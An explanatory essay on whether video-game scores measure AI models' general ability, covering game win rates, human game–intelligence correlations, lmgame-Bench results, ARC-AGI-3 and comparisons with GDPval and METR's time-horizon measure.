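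That assessment was accurate for GPT-4o mini but is too negative for some later models. These are the win rates in six of the games. Olets is a simulator-based program that won an international General Video Game AI competition. "Human-made Sokoban" uses harder levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-r3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Olets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 8% | 28% | 80% | 100% |
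| Escape | 4% | 60% | 96% | 68% |
| Zelda | 0% | 64% | 76% | 76% |
| Sokoban | 0% | 56% | 68% | 24% |
| Human-made Sokoban | 0% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Average | 2% | 39% | 54% | 54% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the simulator-based programs were strongest overall, but Gemini 3 Flash and Olets had the same average. All nine language models failed at Boulderdash, where the player has to avoid fast enemies and can get trapped by falling rocks.

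Togelius and his colleagues propose a more demanding test in a 2026 paper. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, an AI would have to beat each of the 100 highest-ranked games on either Steam or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on them and in about as much playing time as a person would need. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* puts that time at "perhaps tens of hours" for a skilled person. AI GameStore draws on the same charts but gives players two minutes, so it mostly tests whether a player catches on quickly rather than whether the player keeps improving, which is what Togelius wants to know.

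### Which of his claims still hold

The 2026 paper says that a language model faces "almost certain failure" in a game it hasn't seen. This is no longer true in general. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, even with ARC Prize's Standard harness. Those games are small and turn-based, so the claim may still hold for a large new game with a 3D world. But the paper expected models to fail because the game was unfamiliar, and that alone is no longer enough to make the best models fail.

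Togelius and his colleagues also argue that language models succeed at well-known games only with elaborate software made for each game. Claude Fable 5 is one counterexample, since it completed Pokémon FireRed from screenshots. Another model won NetHack, an old and notoriously difficult dungeon game, with the help of special software that it wrote itself. In January 2026, the blogger Kenny was convinced that a model could win only if a person carefully designed its harness. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that GPT-6 Astra won on September 21, on its third attempt, with a harness whose code Kenny neither wrote nor read. Because Astra wrote the harness, the software is evidence of the model's ability rather than of someone else's. However, Astra could consult NetHack's source code, so the win is weak evidence of how well it would play unseen games.

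The paper also claims that general game playing is a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". The second part was doubtful from the start, since Google DeepMind had already presented SIMA 2 in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as an agent that sees the screen, uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and is meant to work in any game world. It has played No Man's Sky and Valheim, among others. Popular Science mentions it as a sign of progress, but playing in a world and following instructions there is still far from winning 100 games.

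The claim that has held up best is that language models can't build up knowledge of a game over many hours. Epoch AI, a research group, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play part of the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models could experiment in the earlier ones. A person would need 60 to 120 hours for 30 playthroughs, at two to four hours each. None of the models improved, and all stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21.

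Those three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may learn better, but newer models also have trouble with games that reward long experience. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played the card game Slay the Spire at its highest difficulty. They struggled late in the game and, according to the headline, died from too much caution.

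A leading AI company could now easily afford to run Togelius's test to find out whether late-2026 models would pass it. GPT-6 Astra's Portal run would have cost $571 at normal prices, according to Tom's Hardware. Even at ten times that cost per game, 100 games would come to about $570,000. Finding suitable games would be harder. Games near the top of the charts usually have guides online, so the testers would have to use games released after the model finished training. They would also need a rule about looking things up, since many people who get stuck in a new game search for the answer within minutes.

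## Whether game scores predict other abilities

A model that could win 100 new games, each within tens of hours, might still be no better than other models at anything else. To find out, researchers need to compare models' game scores with their performance outside games, the same kind of evidence they sought for the bar exam and MedQA. People who play games well tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but there is much less evidence about models.

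### Games and intelligence tests in people

Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015), in *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence*, had 188 university students play 12 commercial video games in a laboratory and take 11 intelligence tests. They estimated a general factor, like Spearman's g, from each set of scores. The two factors correlated at 0.93. But the games were brain-training games, which closely resemble intelligence tests, so a close match was likely.

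In *Intelligence and video games* (2019), Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues repeated the study with ten games of other kinds, including shooters, sports games and platform games. The 134 students, who had almost no experience with these games, also took six tests of reasoning, spatial ability and speed. The correlation between the game factor and the test factor was 0.79. The team suggests that the correlation fell because the games were less complex and the tests covered fewer abilities.

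Both figures describe sets of games, and a single game is a much weaker predictor. Scores on one test of abstract reasoning correlated with scores on the ten individual games at between 0.19 and 0.60. The researchers had picked these games from more than 30, leaving out any that depended mainly on memory, vocabulary or physical skill. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly until they adjusted it, so 0.79 is probably slightly too high.

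*Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* (Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues, 2017) compared experienced players' rank in League of Legends with their scores on a matrix test, in which a person works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. In the game, which was not chosen for its resemblance to a test, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Among the 56 players recruited, rank and test score had a correlation of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.60).

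More practice doesn't seem to explain this. In a separate set of over 17,000 League of Legends players, the number of games played had a correlation of only 0.02 with skill rating once players had reached a stable rank. But the 56 players were nearly all young men, and a player's rank also depends on teammates. The study can't show whether reasoning ability helps people win or playing improves their reasoning.

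The size of these correlations is easier to judge as a prediction. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chance that someone in the top half on one is also in the top half on the other is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. With no correlation, the chance is 50%.

| Study | People | Correlation | Chance of also being in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-training games, 2015 | 188 | 0.93 (between factors) | 88% |
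| Ten games of other kinds, 2019 | 134 | 0.79 (between factors) | 79% |
| League of Legends, 2017 | 56 | 0.44 | 65% |

Older research suggests that the link between game scores and intelligence depends partly on learning. In a 1989 study of Space Fortress, an arcade-style game that psychologists built, the correlation between game scores and intelligence test scores rose from 0.28 to 0.68 over repeated sessions. According to Kokkinakis and colleagues, intelligence predicted how fast people improved, but not how well they played at first. This fits Chollet's view that intelligence is the efficiency of learning. A two-minute session, like those in AI GameStore, may therefore end before a game becomes most informative about a person.

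### Why the human result may not hold for models

The correlations in these studies come from differences between people, who learned the games in similar ways. A model can reach the same score in a different way. Quiroga and colleagues cite a study in which people's results on 15 custom levels of Portal 2 had a correlation of 0.78 with their reasoning ability. GPT-6 Astra's completion of the first Portal isn't comparable evidence of its reasoning ability, because it may have read the solutions.

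There is also direct evidence that tests can relate to each other differently in models than in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave language models several tests that psychologists use with people. Across ten models, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but one part, a matrix test with images, correlated at only 0.09.

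In people, matrix tests are among the best single measures of general intelligence, which is why the League of Legends study used one. In models, scores on the image version predicted scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (a correlation of 0.87, from just six models) but not general performance. Trouble reading images may partly explain this. Even so, game scores that predict models' matrix scores could be poor predictors of their other abilities.

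### Six games with optional help

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Candy Crush, Ace Attorney, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the number puzzle 2048. In Ace Attorney, the player is a defense lawyer who has to find contradictions in testimony.

The harness has modules that testers can switch on or off. For the four grid games, the perception module replaces the picture with text from the game's own data, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), gives detailed results. Each cell in this table shows the score without the modules, then with them:

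| Model | Sokoban | Tetris | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 → 8 | 31 → 42 | 106 → 647 | 8 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 → 4.3 | 12.3 → 23.3 | 177 → 416 | 8 → 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 13 → 16.3 | 126 → 484 | 3 → 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 14.7 → 14 | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 |
| Random play | 0 | 10.2 | 117 | 0 |

In Candy Crush, o3 did slightly worse than random play without the modules but had the best score of any model with them, though the o3 scores mostly come from single runs. So before asking what a Candy Crush score predicts, we have to know which modules the model used, if any.

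Switching on one module at a time helps explain why a model fails. In Sokoban, o4-mini scored 1.3 with no help, 1.3 with memory and 5.3 with perception, so its main problem was reading the board. In 2048, memory helped Llama 4 Maverick more than perception did, raising its score from 44.6 to 98.1. But random play scores 100.4 in that game, so memory only brought the model up to about chance level.

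The design is flawed because o3 writes the lessons in the memory module for every model, so a weaker model's score with the module partly reflects o3's ability.

### What eight models can show

To find out what the games measure, Hu and colleagues compared models' ranks in each game with their ranks on 20 other benchmarks. Ranks in Sokoban correlated with ranks in mathematics and coding, Tetris and 2048 with pattern-spotting puzzles, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney with language. They left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

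This analysis used only eight of the 13 models. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r among n models is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

For a correlation of 0.8 among eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.96, or from a weak link to a nearly perfect one. With all 13 models, it would run from 0.45 to 0.94. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the models as independent and four of the eight came from OpenAI. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 correlations, and about five of these would look statistically significant by chance even if no game were related to any benchmark.

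Hu and colleagues also predicted each game's ranking from ranks in five subject areas. For Sokoban, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ranking. This is less impressive than it sounds. An ordinary model with five predictors and a constant, fitted to eight data points, gets a correlation of around 0.85 from random numbers. (The team allowed no negative weights, so its chance level is lower.)

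The weights are also unstable. For Tetris, the weight for mathematics is 1.98 in one version of the analysis, but it drops to 0.005 when puzzles and general knowledge replace language and physics as subject areas.

A more basic problem is that the 2025 paper's table of ranks can't be right. It puts GPT-4o first on all four mathematics benchmarks, ahead of the reasoning models o1 and o3. Reversing the ranks doesn't fix the table, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then lead on two of the four. If the team used these ranks to calculate the correlations, the correlations are wrong too.

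Memorization also complicates the Ace Attorney scores. The team asked 11 models to reproduce the game's script, and the closer a model came, the better it tended to play (a correlation of 0.77). The team then retested six of the models after changing the names, rewording the text and asking the models to reason through each step. Among these six, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The team reports that the correlation disappeared, but 0.62 is not statistically significant mainly because six models are so few.

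### Good models are good at most things

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because models that are better at one thing are usually better at others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities in models, scores on two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a knowledge benchmark. Often they didn't. In some comparisons, scores correlated more strongly between benchmarks with the same answer format than between benchmarks meant to measure the same ability.

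The study didn't include games, because it excluded tasks with more than one turn. But it suggests that a correlation between Sokoban and mathematics is weak evidence that the two share a particular skill. To look for such a skill, researchers would first have to remove the effect of general ability. If a game and a mathematics test have a correlation of r with each other, and correlations of a and b with general ability, what remains is

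(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If r is 0.8 and a and b are both 0.9, the result is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, so the strong correlation almost disappears.

Ying and colleagues found that the ranking of their seven models on AI GameStore had a correlation of 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. This is good evidence that the games measure some of the same abilities as the index, but it also means they added little to what the index already showed. Correlations for particular abilities were weaker, such as 0.66 between games with hidden rules and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Ying and colleagues call these results preliminary.

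Scores on some other games have a weaker correlation with other measures of ability. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) tested models on text games based on the television series Squid Game. The results had a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers. The paper suggests that performance in changing situations may be largely independent of performance on fixed questions. That is possible, but a noisy game would also produce a low correlation, even if it required the same abilities as the benchmark.

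### Training on one game and testing on something else

An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In one described in *LMGAME-BENCH*, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified versions of Sokoban or Tetris and then tested it on other tasks. If a game exercises a skill that another task needs, training on the game should help with that task.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
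|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks), 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (finding a product in an online shop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban more than tripled the model's Blocksworld score and also improved its performance at online shopping, a very different task. It did not improve mathematics, and it made the model worse at database queries. So practice at Sokoban improved neither mathematics nor coding, although models' Sokoban rankings correlated with their rankings in both. The simplest explanation is that more capable models do better at all three.

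The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model was already near 90% on GSM8K, which left little room to improve, and a large model might learn something more general from the same games. In the conference slides *Lmgame Bench*, Hu and colleagues also report transfer in the other direction, with training on GSM8K improving the model's Tetris play.

### Useful models with very low game scores

In March 2026, the leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* points out that the timing was odd, because demand for AI coding tools such as Claude Code was at a record high. People were paying for these models to do software work even though the models failed at puzzles that members of the public could solve. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores were therefore a poor guide to whether they were worth buying for that work.

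This is a serious objection to using games to measure how capable AI is. Gregory Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, answered it in the interview. He agreed that Claude Code was extremely good, but said that developers had trained the models heavily for coding, which he called a narrow domain. He thought the models did badly on the games because the games were outside their training. If he is right, ARC-AGI-3 measured how well a model learns in an unfamiliar setting, and a model can be very useful without being good at that.

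This is a convincing account of what the test is for. A programmer who asks a model to fix a bug supplies the code and a description of the problem, and the model was trained on millions of similar programs, so it rarely has to discover from scratch what the goal is or what its actions do. But "narrow" is a questionable word for software, since so much other work depends on it.

The reply is less convincing as an explanation of why the scores were so low. ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded the models' private reasoning between moves, which lowered their scores a lot later in the year. The format of the games also mattered. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules, and people lost the efficiency advantage they had on the original games. The text versions weren't exact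 copies, because some of the puzzles are spatial. But the model could evidently discover unfamiliar rules when it didn't also have to interpret a grid of 4,096 cells.

*Schema* (2026), a paper on the harness of that name, also concludes that leading models had the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. In their developers' own coding tools, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14 and 15 of the 25 public games, respectively. With Schema, each completed all 25. Both models were newer than the March models, so the result doesn't show how the March models would have done.

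Lukas Donkers, a game developer at the Foundation, told Push to Talk that he expected only a completely new kind of AI system to saturate the test. Language models saturated it within months. He had mistaken a low score, which showed only how particular models performed with a particular harness, for a limit on what language models could ever learn.

### Measures built from real work

People who want to know how useful a model is can test it on work directly. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan, on their own work. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

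In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. About six months later, newer models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. In a 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it timed skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and recorded which ones models could do. It then fitted a curve of the form

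P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.7. It will then complete about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

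GDPval and METR's time horizon both measure things that games can't. GDPval shows whether a professional would accept the finished work, including its layout and tone, and it covers many kinds of jobs. METR's time horizon rates tasks of very different difficulty by how long they take human experts, a scale that managers can understand.

The length of a game that an AI can finish doesn't measure its time horizon. People take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft, and a team of Gemini agents finished it once, but a single success doesn't give the team a 45-hour time horizon. Minecraft also lets players die hundreds of times and carry on, whereas a software task may fail because of one unnoticed mistake.

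Games can show how a model handles a situation that nobody has explained to it. GDPval provides instructions and files, and only the finished product is graded, so a model with enough professional knowledge can do well without learning anything new. METR's tasks involve many steps and some exploration, but they also state the goal and mostly use programming tools that the model knows from training. A new game can leave both the goal and the rules unexplained, and its software can count every wasted move. Scoring a game also takes little human effort, while GDPval's main results depend on experts' time and judgment.

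This difference could matter more in some jobs than in others. A new employee often has to learn how an undocumented internal system behaves and which of the written procedures people follow. A model's score on unfamiliar games might predict how well it learns such things, perhaps better than GDPval does, but none of these studies tested that. A direct test would give a few dozen models the same unfamiliar office software for a week and check whether their game scores or their GDPval scores better predicted which models learned to use it.
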